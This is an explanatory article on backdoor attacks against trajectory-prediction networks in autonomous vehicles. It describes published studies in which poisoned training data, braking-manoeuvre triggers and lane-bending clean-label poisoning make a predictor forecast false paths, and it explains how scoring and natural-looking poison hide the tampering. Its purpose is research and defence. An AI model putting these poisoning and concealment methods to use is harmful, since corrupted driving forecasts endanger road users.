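# Backdoors in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles

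## How autonomous vehicles predict traffic, and what a backdoor is

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. An autonomous vehicle needs these forecasts to choose its own path, and most of the models that produce them are neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants in a network during training. The network performs normally until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it gives the output the attacker wanted. In traffic, the trigger can be an ordinary event such as another car braking. Security researchers were publishing on backdoors in image recognition by 2017 and in trajectory prediction by about 2023.

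### From sensors to steering

In one example, an autonomous vehicle, called the *ego vehicle*, is in the left lane of a one-way city street. A slower car drives ahead in the right lane, a third car follows it closely, and the ego vehicle is about to pass both.

The perception step receives camera images, radar returns and distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner). It outputs a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and type. A localisation step finds the ego vehicle's position by comparing the sensor data with a stored map.

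Tracking takes a new list of detected objects several times a second and works out which entries belong to the same car. The baseline tracker in *Argoverse* (2019), the paper behind a widely used driving dataset, predicts where each known object will be by assuming constant velocity, then matches these predictions to the new detections. It keeps an unmatched object for up to five frames, so a car briefly hidden behind a van keeps its identity. The output is a track for each road user, which is a series of timed positions.

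The prediction module takes the tracks and the map and outputs a sequence of future positions. The most important forecast here is for the slower car ahead, the *target vehicle*, which is predicted to stay in its lane. The planner uses this forecast, the map and the route to compare candidate paths for the ego vehicle. It sends one to the controller, which converts it into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle repeats. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) calls forecasts the "primary inputs in motion planning". If the forecast wrongly shows the target vehicle drifting left, the planner may brake even though the target vehicle has stayed in its lane.

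Some leading developers no longer build the chain in quite this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that the company trains end to end, using errors in the final output to adjust every part. The model's World Decoder both forecasts other road users' movements and generates the car's own trajectories. Waymo keeps objects and road layout as explicit intermediate outputs, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), also show one decoder producing both driving actions and predictions about other road users. Tesla and Wayve have gone further towards a single network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (December 2025). *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), from General Motors, describes a jointly trained system that still produces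 tracks and maps engineers can read.

Some autonomous driving systems still have a separate prediction module. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 paper by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, names Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware as examples. Autoware version 2.0.0 also offers a learned planner, but an operator has to select it with a launch setting, so the separate module presumably remains in use. Autoware's *Diffusion Planner* uses one model to output both the ego vehicle's trajectory and the predicted motion of other objects. The Japanese company Tier IV planned to introduce this kind of architecture at 50 locations from early 2026, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that most other companies use modular systems, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI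 is the future of self-driving*. He works for a competitor of those companies, and his description does not match Waymo's account of its own system.

Experimental results from a stand-alone predictor apply most directly to cars that use one. In a merged network, the same training shapes both the forecasts and the car's own path, so claims about attacks on such networks need separate evidence.

### The prediction task

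Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, define the task by its input and output. The input is a vehicle's position, seen from above, at each of the last *O* time steps, plus the lanes of the map as lists of points. The output is the vehicle's position at each of the next *T* steps. In *Argoverse*, *O* is 20 and *T* is 30, at ten steps a second, so models use two seconds of past motion to predict the next three. On the nuScenes dataset, Zhang and colleagues used four past positions to predict twelve future ones at two a second, or six seconds of motion from two seconds of history. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge, models predict eight seconds of motion from one second of history.

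The examples come from two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse. nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Argoverse holds 324,557 five-second sequences from Miami and Pittsburgh, and its successor, Argoverse 2, holds 250,000 longer ones from six American cities.

This data doesn't need to be labeled by hand, because the recording already contains what each car did next, and training uses that as the correct answer. Wilson and colleagues rightly count this as a great advantage of the task, but it also means that anyone who can edit the recordings can also change the correct answers. *Argoverse* reports that its collection is too large for anyone to verify every trajectory.

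A car approaching a junction may go straight, turn or stop, and its motion over the past two seconds is often consistent with all three. Many models therefore predict several possible trajectories for a road user, usually with a probability for each. This is called multimodal prediction, and models commonly predict five or six trajectories.

### How one car's motion enters another car's forecast

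Drivers react to each other, so a predictor that processed each car separately would miss those reactions. Most recent models account for them with a mechanism called attention.

The network first converts each road user's track into a list of numbers that summarises its motion. To forecast the target vehicle's motion, it compares the target's list with those of the other road users and computes a weight for each road user, including the target. The weights add up to one. In the street scene, they might be 0.6 for the target vehicle's own track, 0.3 for the ego vehicle alongside and 0.1 for the car behind. The network then takes the weighted average of the lists and uses it to make the forecast. If the car behind brakes, its list changes and its weight can change too, which changes the forecast for the target vehicle.

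In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) attack a predictor called AutoBot. It alternates between attention across road users and attention across time steps, so it can relate one car's behaviour at one moment to another car's behaviour at the next.

The network learns how to set these weights during training, and no traffic law or principle of causation limits which car may influence which. A car that brakes usually makes the car behind it slow down, and the network learns this from thousands of examples. It will also learn a link between a car and the vehicle behind it if the training data contain one. Messaoud and colleagues showed that a manoeuvre behind the target vehicle can serve as a trigger, even though it ought to have little bearing on the target's future.

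Designers could cut off this route by making the model ignore the neighbours, but its predictions might become less accurate. On Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues compared WIMP, an attention model that uses neighbours and the map, with simpler methods that use neither. The best of WIMP's six guesses ended 2.90 metres from the true position on average, against 4.94 metres for a method that copies the most similar past trajectories. The gain was small when each method made only one guess. WIMP's average error was then 7.71 metres, against 8.28 for a simple recurrent network. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate what the neighbours contribute.

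### Scoring a forecast

Those distances come from two standard measures. Write $y_t$ for the true position at step $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between them over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert$$

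For a model that returns $k$ alternatives, the usual practice is to score only the best:

$$\text{minADE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\text{ADE}_j,\qquad \text{minFDE}_k=\min_{j\le k}\text{FDE}_j$$

Suppose the target vehicle travels straight at 10 metres per second. After one, two and three seconds it is at (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), where the second number is the distance towards the ego vehicle's lane. A model predicts three possible trajectories.

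| Forecast | Predicted positions (m) | Errors (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, a little slower | (9, 0), (18, 0), (27, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Change into the ego vehicle's lane | (10, 1), (20, 2.5), (30, 4) | 1, 2.5, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Emergency stop | (5, 0), (5, 0), (5, 0) | 5, 15, 25 | 15 | 25 |

The minADE is 2 metres and the minFDE is 3 metres, both from the top row. Deleting the emergency-stop forecast, or replacing it with one that takes the car off the road, would change neither number. *Argoverse* notes that one good forecast with four bad ones gets the same score as five good ones. The metrics work this way because a driver who went straight might well have turned, and a model should not be penalized for predicting a sensible alternative. But a planner may act on any of the alternatives, particularly one with a high probability.

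The definition of minADE varies slightly. *Argoverse* uses the ADE of the forecast with the lowest FDE, whereas *ProIn* (2024), a paper on a newer prediction model, uses the lowest ADE of any forecast, as in the formula above. Both give 2 metres in the example. The number of forecasts counted affects the score far more. The winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition had an FDE of 4.61 metres when Wilson and colleagues counted a single forecast and 1.36 metres when they counted the best of six. The competition ranked its entries by a variant that adds a penalty if the model gave its closest forecast a low probability. The penalty reflects how much probability the model gave to the other forecasts, but not where those forecasts led.

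Messaoud and colleagues suggest that best-of-*k* scoring could help conceal a backdoor. It counts only the best of a model's *k* predictions, so changes confined to the others don't affect the score on clean data. They offer this as a likely explanation of their multimodal results and leave a detailed test for later work.

### What a backdoor is

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a neural network. The user sends the network's design, receives the trained weights and checks their accuracy on examples that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer wants to pass this check and still control what the network does on certain inputs. Let $F$ be an honestly trained model, $F_b$ the backdoored one, and $P(x)$ a test that equals 1 when input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. The attacker then aims for

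$$F_b(x)\approx\begin{cases}F(x) & \text{if } P(x)=0\\ r(x) & \text{if } P(x)=1\end{cases}$$

where $r(x)$ is the planted response. The approximation in the top line is loose: the backdoored model has to perform about as well as an honest one, without matching it on every input.

A backdoored network can be thought of as two networks side by side. One does the ordinary job, the other detects only the trigger, and a switch at the end selects between their outputs. The attacker cannot add a second network to the user's design, but training on altered examples can make the same weights perform both functions.

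Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a detector for American traffic signs. They pasted a small yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in training images, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained the network on these and the unaltered images. They reported that the network read 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered images, so a check of overall accuracy would have shown almost nothing wrong. Checking each type of sign separately might have revealed a problem, since accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They did not test the network in a moving car,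 so the experiment doesn't show how a vehicle would have responded to the wrong label.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A company that adapts a downloaded model can therefore inherit its backdoor.

For trajectory prediction, researchers usually assume a less powerful attacker. In the attack by Messaoud and colleagues, the attacker alters a fraction of the training examples (the *poisoning rate*), including their recorded futures, but does not control the training procedure or the final model. The trigger has to be something a car can physically do, because on the road the attacker can influence the ego vehicle's predictor only by driving near the vehicle. Success is also a matter of degree, unlike the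 misreading of a stop sign, because a predicted path can lie half a metre or ten metres from the one the attacker planted. ADE and FDE can measure that distance too.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also require the poisoned examples to look natural enough that someone inspecting the data would not notice them. Accuracy on clean inputs does not guarantee this, because a backdoored model can score well on benchmarks even if its training set contains cars moving in impossible ways.

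### How a test-time attack differs

In a test-time attack, the attacker takes a model trained without tampering and searches for a small change to its input that produces a large error. Zhang and colleagues did this by shifting each past position in a car's normal trajectory by at most one metre, while keeping speed and acceleration within the range of ordinary driving. They adjusted the shifts step by step to increase the prediction error. Across three models and three datasets, the error rose by around 150%, and in 62.2% of attacks the forecast moved by more than half a lane's width.

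The attacker in that setting needs access to the model's internal parameters, or at least to its outputs for many trial inputs. The attacker also has to calculate a path for the particular scene and follow it closely; Zhang and colleagues suggest letting software drive. A backdoor attacker does the difficult work beforehand and needs access to the training data or the training process. Afterwards, the same kind of manoeuvre can work in many scenes without the attacker calculating a new path for each one.

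Making models more robust to small changes in their input would not necessarily remove backdoors. Gu and colleagues argued in 2017 that backdoors would remain a threat even if test-time attacks could be prevented, because part of a neural network's purpose is to recognise a particular feature of an input and treat that input differently.

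## Triggers made from driving manoeuvres

In December 2023, Messaoud and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can edit only training data could later change a forecast by driving a car near the victim. They planted two false responses in the prediction model AutoBot and tried other vehicles' positions and manoeuvres as triggers. The most practical trigger, a car braking in a set place, changed the forecasts after they altered 5% of the training scenes.

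### Planting the trigger and driving it

In each chosen training scene, the attacker gives one nearby vehicle a past track that contains the trigger and replaces the target vehicle's recorded future with the planted response. The trigger vehicle can be a car already in the scene or a new one. The attacker can choose exactly where a new car goes but has to make sure it doesn't collide with anything.

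The victim then trains the network on the altered and unaltered scenes together, and the network learns from the altered ones to give the planted response when the trigger appears.

To trigger the backdoor on the road, the attacker only has to perform the manoeuvre where the ego vehicle's sensors can track it. In the street scene described earlier, the attacker could be driving the car behind the slower car in the right lane. When the attacker brakes, the ego vehicle's predictor forecasts that the slower car will stop, although its driver is doing nothing unusual.

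The trigger has to be a manoeuvre that a car can drive. Messaoud and colleagues also require that it should not endanger the attacker, and they sized their manoeuvres for a lane 2.8 metres wide and a car 1.77 metres wide. In an April 2024 version of the paper, they explain that they added random noise to the triggers because no driver repeats a manoeuvre exactly.

The planted response does not have to be physically drivable, because it exists only as numbers in the training data and later in the model's output. It could in principle show a turn sharper than any car can make. But a person or program checking the data would easily notice an impossible path, so the attacker has good reason to make the response look roughly drivable.

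### Four triggers and two responses

The study sorts triggers by what the network has to recognise. The names in brackets are the paper's own.

| Trigger | What the attacking vehicle does | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Position (spatial) | Occupies a set place relative to the target | 25 m ahead or 25 m behind, along the lane |
| Manoeuvre (temporal) | Changes speed in a set way, anywhere near the target | Braking, or slowing, speeding up and slowing again |
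| Two cars (behavioural) | Moves in step with another car | An inserted car copying one already in the scene |
| Combined (composite) | Performs a set manoeuvre in a set place | Braking, for example behind the target |

A road feature, such as a particular type of crossing, could also serve as a trigger. Messaoud and colleagues left this for later work, partly because prediction models represent maps in different ways.

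For the braking trigger, the attacking vehicle slows at a constant rate and stops after two seconds, which is as much past motion as the model usually receives. If its initial speed is $v_0$, the distance it has covered by time $t$ is

$$x(t)=v_0\left(t-\frac{t^2}{2t'}\right),\qquad t'=2\ \text{s}$$

The manoeuvre stops a car in two seconds, whatever its starting speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second must decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but within an ordinary car's ability. It covers 4.4 metres in the first half-second and 0.6 metres in the last, and stops after 10 metres, half the distance it would have covered at constant speed. A car at 20 metres per second would need twice that deceleration, about the limit for tyres on a dry road. The manoeuvre is therefore realistic in city traffic but much less so on a motorway.

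In one planted response, the target vehicle slows along its original path with a similar braking curve. In the other, it veers to the right, and only its sideways movement changes. Most trajectories in nuScenes are straight, so both responses differ enough from ordinary driving that the experimenters can measure whether the model has learned them.

### What the experiments measured

Messaoud and colleagues trained AutoBot on nuScenes with the official split, which has 32,186 training instances. A poisoning rate of 5% means about 1,600 altered instances, and 30% means almost 9,700.

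They then measured two errors. The clean error is the distance between the forecast and the true path in unaltered scenes, and a large rise in it might make the victim suspicious. The second error is the distance between the forecast and the planted response when they added the trigger to every evaluation scene, and a low value means that the backdoor works.

With one forecast per vehicle, the untampered model had a clean ADE of 3.5 metres and an FDE of 7.8 metres. Judging by the differences the paper reports, its forecasts were much further from the planted braking response, at roughly 8.4 metres ADE and 21 metres FDE. The table shows how close the poisoned models came to that response at a 30% poisoning rate.

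| Trigger | Distance from planted braking, ADE / FDE (m) | Clean error, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Position, ahead or behind | about 3.4 / 6 | 3.9 / 9 |
| Braking anywhere | 4.1 / 8.8 | 5.2 / 11.9 |
| Slowing, speeding up, slowing | 2.9 / 4.9 | 3.8 / 8.7 |
| Two cars | 2.4 / 8.2 | almost unchanged (measured at 10%) |

The position triggers needed the 30% poisoning rate. At 10%, the forecasts' ADE from the planted response was 5.6 metres for the car ahead, 5.9 for the car behind, and more than 6.4 for braking at a random position. Raising the rate to 30% helped, but also raised the clean error from 3.5 to 5.2 metres, which a victim would probably notice.

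The two-car trigger barely affected the clean error and had the lowest ADE against the planted response. Messaoud and colleagues count it among the most effective triggers. However, its forecasts ended 8.2 metres from the planted endpoint, further away than those for the position triggers. The researchers did not pursue it because the attacker would have to drive two cars in step through traffic.

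### Braking in a set place

The combined trigger needs only one car. The paper's summary of its attacks describes this trigger as hard to execute, but the detailed sections describe the two-car trigger that way, and the 2024 version says the advantage of the combined trigger is that it is easy to execute.

At 5% poisoning with the braking response, the distance between forecast and planted response was about the same as the model's ordinary error on clean data. The clean error rose by less than a metre. As a further check, Messaoud and colleagues measured how far the forecasts strayed from the path that the target had really taken:

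| Planted response | ADE from true path (m) | FDE from true path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.5 → 6.7 | 8.1 → 16.4 |
| Curve to the right | 3.5 → 4.6 | 8.0 → 11.7 |

The braking result is convincing because, when the trigger was present, the forecasts were on average closer to the planted stop than to what the car really did. If the trigger had only made the forecasts less accurate, they would have moved away from the true path without moving towards the planted stop.

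The evidence for the curve is weaker. The ADE rose by only 1.1 metres, and Messaoud and colleagues do not say where the baseline figures come from. The figures could be from an untampered model facing the same braking car, or from a model in ordinary traffic. If they are from ordinary traffic, part of the rise might be a normal reaction to a car braking nearby rather than an effect of the backdoor. The final error rose by 3.7 metres, more than the width of a lane, but this figure combines sideways error with error along the road.

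### Why rare patterns make better triggers

A simple calculation explains much of the difference between the triggers. Let $p$ be the poisoning rate and $c$ the share of unaltered scenes that happen to contain the trigger pattern anyway. Of all the training scenes with that pattern, the share that carries the planted response is

$$s=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,c}$$

Suppose that a fifth of ordinary scenes have a car about 25 metres behind the target. At 5% poisoning, only about a fifth of the scenes with a car there are poisoned ($s$ = 0.21), and the rest still show the target driving normally. A network that gives a single forecast and is trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of those futures, which is only about a fifth of the way from normal driving to the planted stop. If the pattern occurs in one ordinary scene in a thousand, $s$ is 0.98 and the network can learn to forecast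 almost the full planted stop.

Raising the poisoning rate to 30% increases the share for the common pattern to 0.68. But the network can't distinguish an attacker's car from any other car in the same place, so it now also forecasts a partial stop in a fifth of ordinary scenes, and the clean error rises. Messaoud and colleagues likewise attribute their position results to the dataset already containing cars in those places whose neighbours behave normally. They add that a driver could set off such a trigger by accident.

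Cars often brake, and there is often a car behind the target, but the combined trigger, a car braking to a stop in that position, is less common. It probably still occurs in queues and near traffic lights. The experiments do not show how often ordinary traffic would activate it, which matters to an attacker because accidental activations could expose the backdoor.

The slow–fast–slow pattern supports the same explanation. Messaoud and colleagues chose it by grouping the dataset's trajectories and picking a rare type, and the model learned it better than plain braking. Its speed profile was also fixed, whereas the braking pattern changed with the car's initial speed. A fixed pattern is easier to learn but harder to use, since the attacker must reach the right speed before starting.

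### Why a car behind the target can be the trigger

The combined trigger worked even when the braking car was behind the target. Models without backdoors also react to vehicles that should not affect their predictions.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people label each recorded Waymo scene, marking every road user that might influence the autonomous vehicle. Road users counted as relevant if any of the five marked them, and on average only 13% were marked. The researchers then deleted the rest, which should not have changed the correct forecast.

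In the prediction models tested, the error in a scene changed by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25 to 38% of the original error. The error hardly changed in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre. In one of these, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the vehicle later made. The labels covered only influences on the recording vehicle, so the study measured only forecasts of that vehicle's path.

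*Curb Your Attention* (2024) similarly reports that accurate predictors often rely heavily on vehicles that have no causal influence on the target. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) finds that a small group of surrounding vehicles improves forecasts, while a larger group makes them worse.

An attacker can exploit this sensitivity. Because the network already gives some weight to the car behind, the poisoned scenes only have to make the link between that car and the prediction stronger and more specific.

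Placing the trigger car behind the target also helps an attacker who wants the forecast to be wrong. A car behind can brake without affecting the target, which drives on while the ego vehicle's predictor predicts that it will stop. If a car ahead brakes, the target will often slow down too, making the forecast correct.

### How best-of-*k* scoring can hide the change

The results so far come from models that make one forecast. Messaoud and colleagues also trained AutoBot to make five forecasts and scored the closest one. The model learned both planted responses about as well as before. Raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 30% brought the best forecast only 0.4 metres closer to the braking response on average, and hardly changed the result for the curve.

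This scoring ignores changes to the other four forecasts on clean data. It also shrinks the gap between an untampered model and a poisoned one when the trigger is present. With five forecasts, an untampered model already came within 3.3 metres ADE of the planted stop, compared with roughly 8.4 metres with one forecast, presumably because one of the five often had the car slowing down.

The paper also shows the full set of forecasts for two randomly chosen scenes, one for each planted response, from models with 30% poisoning. In the braking scene, the trigger changed the forecasts from long and varied to short and bunched together. In the other, it made all the forecasts turn in the planted direction, so a planner would have had no correct forecast to use. Two examples can't show how often this happens.

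Messaoud and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that displacement errors do not clearly separate successful attacks from failed ones. They proposed the miss rate, which counts a case as a miss when none of the predicted endpoints falls within a set distance of the true one. This would give a yes-or-no result, but they reported no figures for it. It also has a similar weakness, because one endpoint within that distance is enough to avoid a miss, regardless of the other forecasts and the probabilities the model assigns them.

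### How far the results reach

The 2023 experiments used one model and one dataset, and the researchers inserted the triggers into recordings. Nobody drove a trigger manoeuvre in front of a working perception system, where tracking errors could distort it or another vehicle could block the view. The tests were also open-loop, meaning that they compared forecasts with recorded paths and no vehicle acted on the forecasts.

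The lowest poisoning rate tested was 5%. This may be realistic when a dishonest supplier sells a company a small dataset, but in a large fleet's recordings it would mean altering a great deal of data. The results do not show whether 0.5% would be enough.

AutoBot also never reproduced the planted responses exactly. Even when every training scene contained the trigger and the braking response, the error stayed above two metres. The error for the curve hardly fell below the clean model's ordinary error. Messaoud and colleagues suggest that the responses were hard to fit because they depended on the target's initial speed and, for braking, on its path, so the network had to learn a rule instead of one fixed trajectory. An attacker could therefore expect to make the predictor forecast a stop, but not to control the predicted stopping point to within a metre.

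The same team has since addressed the first of these limits in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*. They added a second model, Wayformer, and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. Waymo researchers developed Wayformer, which is one of the models that Roelofs and colleagues had found sensitive to irrelevant vehicles. According to the abstract on IBM Research's website, poisoning as little as 5% of the training samples can "reliably hijack future predictions" across both models and both datasets. The article keeps the four trigger types but now calls manoeuvre triggers kinetic and two-car triggers coordinated. It also proposes a defence that filters out vehicles with unusually high attention weights.

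This makes it much less likely that the backdoor depended on a quirk of AutoBot or nuScenes. The public abstract gives no error figures, so it does not show how closely Wayformer reproduced the planted responses or which triggers worked at 5%.

A related experiment suggests that a network can reproduce a planted movement very precisely if the movement is always the same. *BadHMP* (Xu, Wang and Chang, 2024) attacked models that take the positions of a person's joints and predict where each will move over the next second. Robots working near people may need such forecasts. The trigger replaced the left arm's motion with one from another recording, scaled to the person's build. The planted response moved the whole body along a path taken from a recording.

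The experiments covered two models and two datasets. In one pairing of model and dataset, with 10% of the training samples poisoned, the forecast joints were on average 7 millimetres from the planted positions at the one-second mark, compared with 169 millimetres for the untampered model. Error on clean movements rose from 118 to 121 millimetres. With 2% poisoning, the distance from the planted positions was 14 millimetres, though another pairing gave 46.

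The poisoned model thus predicted the planted movement far more accurately than real ones. In these tests, all the poisoned samples took their trigger and response from a single recording, so the model could largely memorise one movement. AutoBot, by contrast, had to adapt its planted stop to each car's speed and path. This fits the explanation Messaoud and colleagues gave for their remaining error, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

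Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training the model further on 30% of the original clean samples. The distance between the model's predictions and the planted movement rose from 7 to 22 millimetres, still far below its error on ordinary movements.

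## Poisoned scenes made to look natural

Messaoud and colleagues planted a curve to the right that leaves a straight lane for no visible reason, so a person who drew the altered scene on a map might notice it. Image backdoors have the same weakness. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that a human inspector can easily spot a training photograph with a visible trigger and a wrong label, and calls attacks that use such photographs dirty-label. In a clean-label attack, the label on each poisoned example looks correct.

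Pourkeshavarz and colleagues published an attack of this kind on trajectory prediction at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2024. They bend the road in the poisoned scenes so that the false future path follows the lane, and an inspector sees a car driving round a bend.

The paper began as *IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, June 2023), which described a different attack. The trigger was the joint behaviour of several vehicles, such as several cars copying the ego vehicle. *IMPOSITION* also used a computer search to look for triggers that would work better than hand-designed ones. The search first allowed any behaviour that a car could physically perform, however dangerous, and a second step made the driving safe while trying to keep its effect on the forecast. The method poisons the training data in the usual sense, because it inserts the attacking vehicles into training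 scenes, although the abstract describes the attack as needing no direct poisoning. The November 2023 version of the preprint replaced this attack with the road-bending method, so a citation of the preprint can refer to either attack.

### Bending the road to fit the false future

In the experiments by Messaoud and colleagues, the attacker drove one car to change the forecast for another. Here the attacker drives the target vehicle itself, and the model mispredicts that vehicle's path. In the street scene from the first section, the attacker would drive the slower car in the right lane. The car's recent motion would contain a slight, deliberate irregularity, and the ego vehicle's predictor would forecast that it is about to move left.

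The attacker first prepares the trigger with an optimisation procedure, which makes small, physically feasible changes to the attacking vehicle's past track and pairs the changed track with a false future. In the paper's formulas, the trigger is a function of the original track, so its exact shape differs from scene to scene. An attacker on the road might therefore need a new path for each situation, as in a test-time attack.

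The second step hides the false future by altering the map. Points on a lane keep their distance along the road but shift sideways. The shift is zero up to a chosen point and then changes smoothly, which turns a straight lane into a curved one. Other vehicles on the altered lanes are shifted with them, since they would otherwise appear to leave the road.

The earlier three-second ADE example included a false forecast through (10, 1), (20, 2.5) and (30, 4), in metres. On a straight road, that path is a lane change. If the attacker bends the lane so that its centre passes through those points, the same path is ordinary lane-keeping.

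The procedure accepts an altered scene only if the false future path stays on the road and points in the direction of the new lane. Because a car cannot take a sharp bend as fast as a straight road, the procedure also shortens any path that is longer than a car could drive around the bend in the available time.

According to the algorithm in the paper, each poisoned scene combines the vehicle's original past track with the altered lanes and the false future. The trigger, a changed past track, does not appear in the training data, so checking only for strange vehicle tracks would not reveal the poisoning. The paper is not fully consistent about this. One of its formulas pairs the altered lanes with the true future, and a passage in the supplement describes the triggers as if they were in the training set. According to the main text, though, the triggers are not directly observable there.

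### How a model learns a trigger it has never seen

Training a model on bent roads does not obviously make it respond to an irregular track on a straight road, so the attacker has to choose bends that have this side effect. Choosing them is a two-level optimisation problem.

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\gamma$ for the attacker's changes to the lanes. The training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ measures the model's error on the training set, including the scenes with altered lanes. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$ measures the distance between the false future and the model's forecast when the trigger appears on an unaltered road. The attacker wants

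$$\min_{\gamma}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}\big(\theta^*(\gamma)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\gamma)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta,\gamma)$$

In the right-hand part, the victim trains the model by finding the weights that best fit the poisoned data. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses lane changes based on how the trained model reacts to the trigger. Solving this exactly would require fully training a model for every set of lane changes the attacker wanted to try.

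Pourkeshavarz and colleagues avoid this with gradient alignment, a technique that researchers had already used to poison image classifiers. A gradient has one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, a small step at a time. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{att}}$ be the gradients of the two losses. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the attack loss by approximately

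$$-\eta\; g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{att}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the attack loss falls. The victim's ordinary training then also teaches the planted response. The attacker therefore adjusts the lanes to minimise

$$\mathcal{A}=1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{att}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{att}}\rVert}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is zero when the gradients point the same way, one when they are at right angles and two when they are opposed. In a toy model with two weights, the attack gradient might be (3, 4). If one set of bends produces a training gradient of (4, 3), then $\mathcal{A}$ is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and nearly every training step the victim takes also helps the attacker. If another set produces (4, −3), $\mathcal{A}$ is 1 and training on those scenes doesn't help the attack.

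The attacker does not have the victim's model, so they compute the gradients on a surrogate, a model they train as a stand-in. They hold the surrogate's weights fixed while adjusting the lanes and occasionally retrain it on the scenes altered so far. This calculation does not guarantee that the poison will work on another model with different weights, so that has to be tested by experiment.

The attack also works better when the attacker alters scenes with large gradients, which move the model's weights further, instead of choosing scenes at random. At a 5% poisoning rate, selecting scenes by gradient raised the success rate from 86% to 91% against the HiVT model and from 71% to 89% against LaneGCN.

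### Two measures of success

Studies of backdoored classifiers usually report the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies and its accuracy on clean inputs. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues defined an equivalent of each measure for forecasts. Both compare the poisoned model's error in a scene, $e_b$, with a clean model's error in the same scene, $e_c$, using either ADE or FDE.

- **Attack success** is the share of triggered scenes in which $e_b-e_c$ is more than 1 metre.
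- **Clean accuracy** is the share of ordinary scenes in which $e_b-e_c$ is less than 0.5 metres.

The invented scenes below show how the counting works.

| Scene | Clean model's error (m) | Poisoned model's error (m) | Growth (m) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered 1 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Triggered 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | No |
| Triggered 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Triggered 4 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.3 | Yes |
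| Ordinary 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Ordinary 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | No |
| Ordinary 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Ordinary 4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

Attack success is two out of four, or 50%, and clean accuracy is three out of four, or 75%. An attacker wants both to be high.

The comparison with a clean model is a strength of the design. The trigger is an unusual track that the attacker built to disturb a forecast, so it might raise a clean model's error too. Subtracting the clean model's error leaves only the error that the poisoning added.

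### Results on six models

The main experiments covered six victim models. Four used Argoverse (HiVT, TNT, MMTransformer and LaneGCN) and two used nuScenes (PGP and LaPred). The surrogate was always a different model from the victim, and the poisoning rate was 5%, which is about 10,300 of Argoverse's 206,000 training sequences. The table gives each victim's ADE results with the surrogate that produced the highest attack success.

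| Victim model | Clean model, ordinary scenes (m) | Poisoned model, ordinary scenes (m) | Poisoned model, triggered scenes (m) | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95% | 91% |
| TNT | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92% | 91% |
| LaneGCN | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86% | 89% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82% | 80% |
| LaPred | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89% | 77% |
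| PGP | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91% | 74% |

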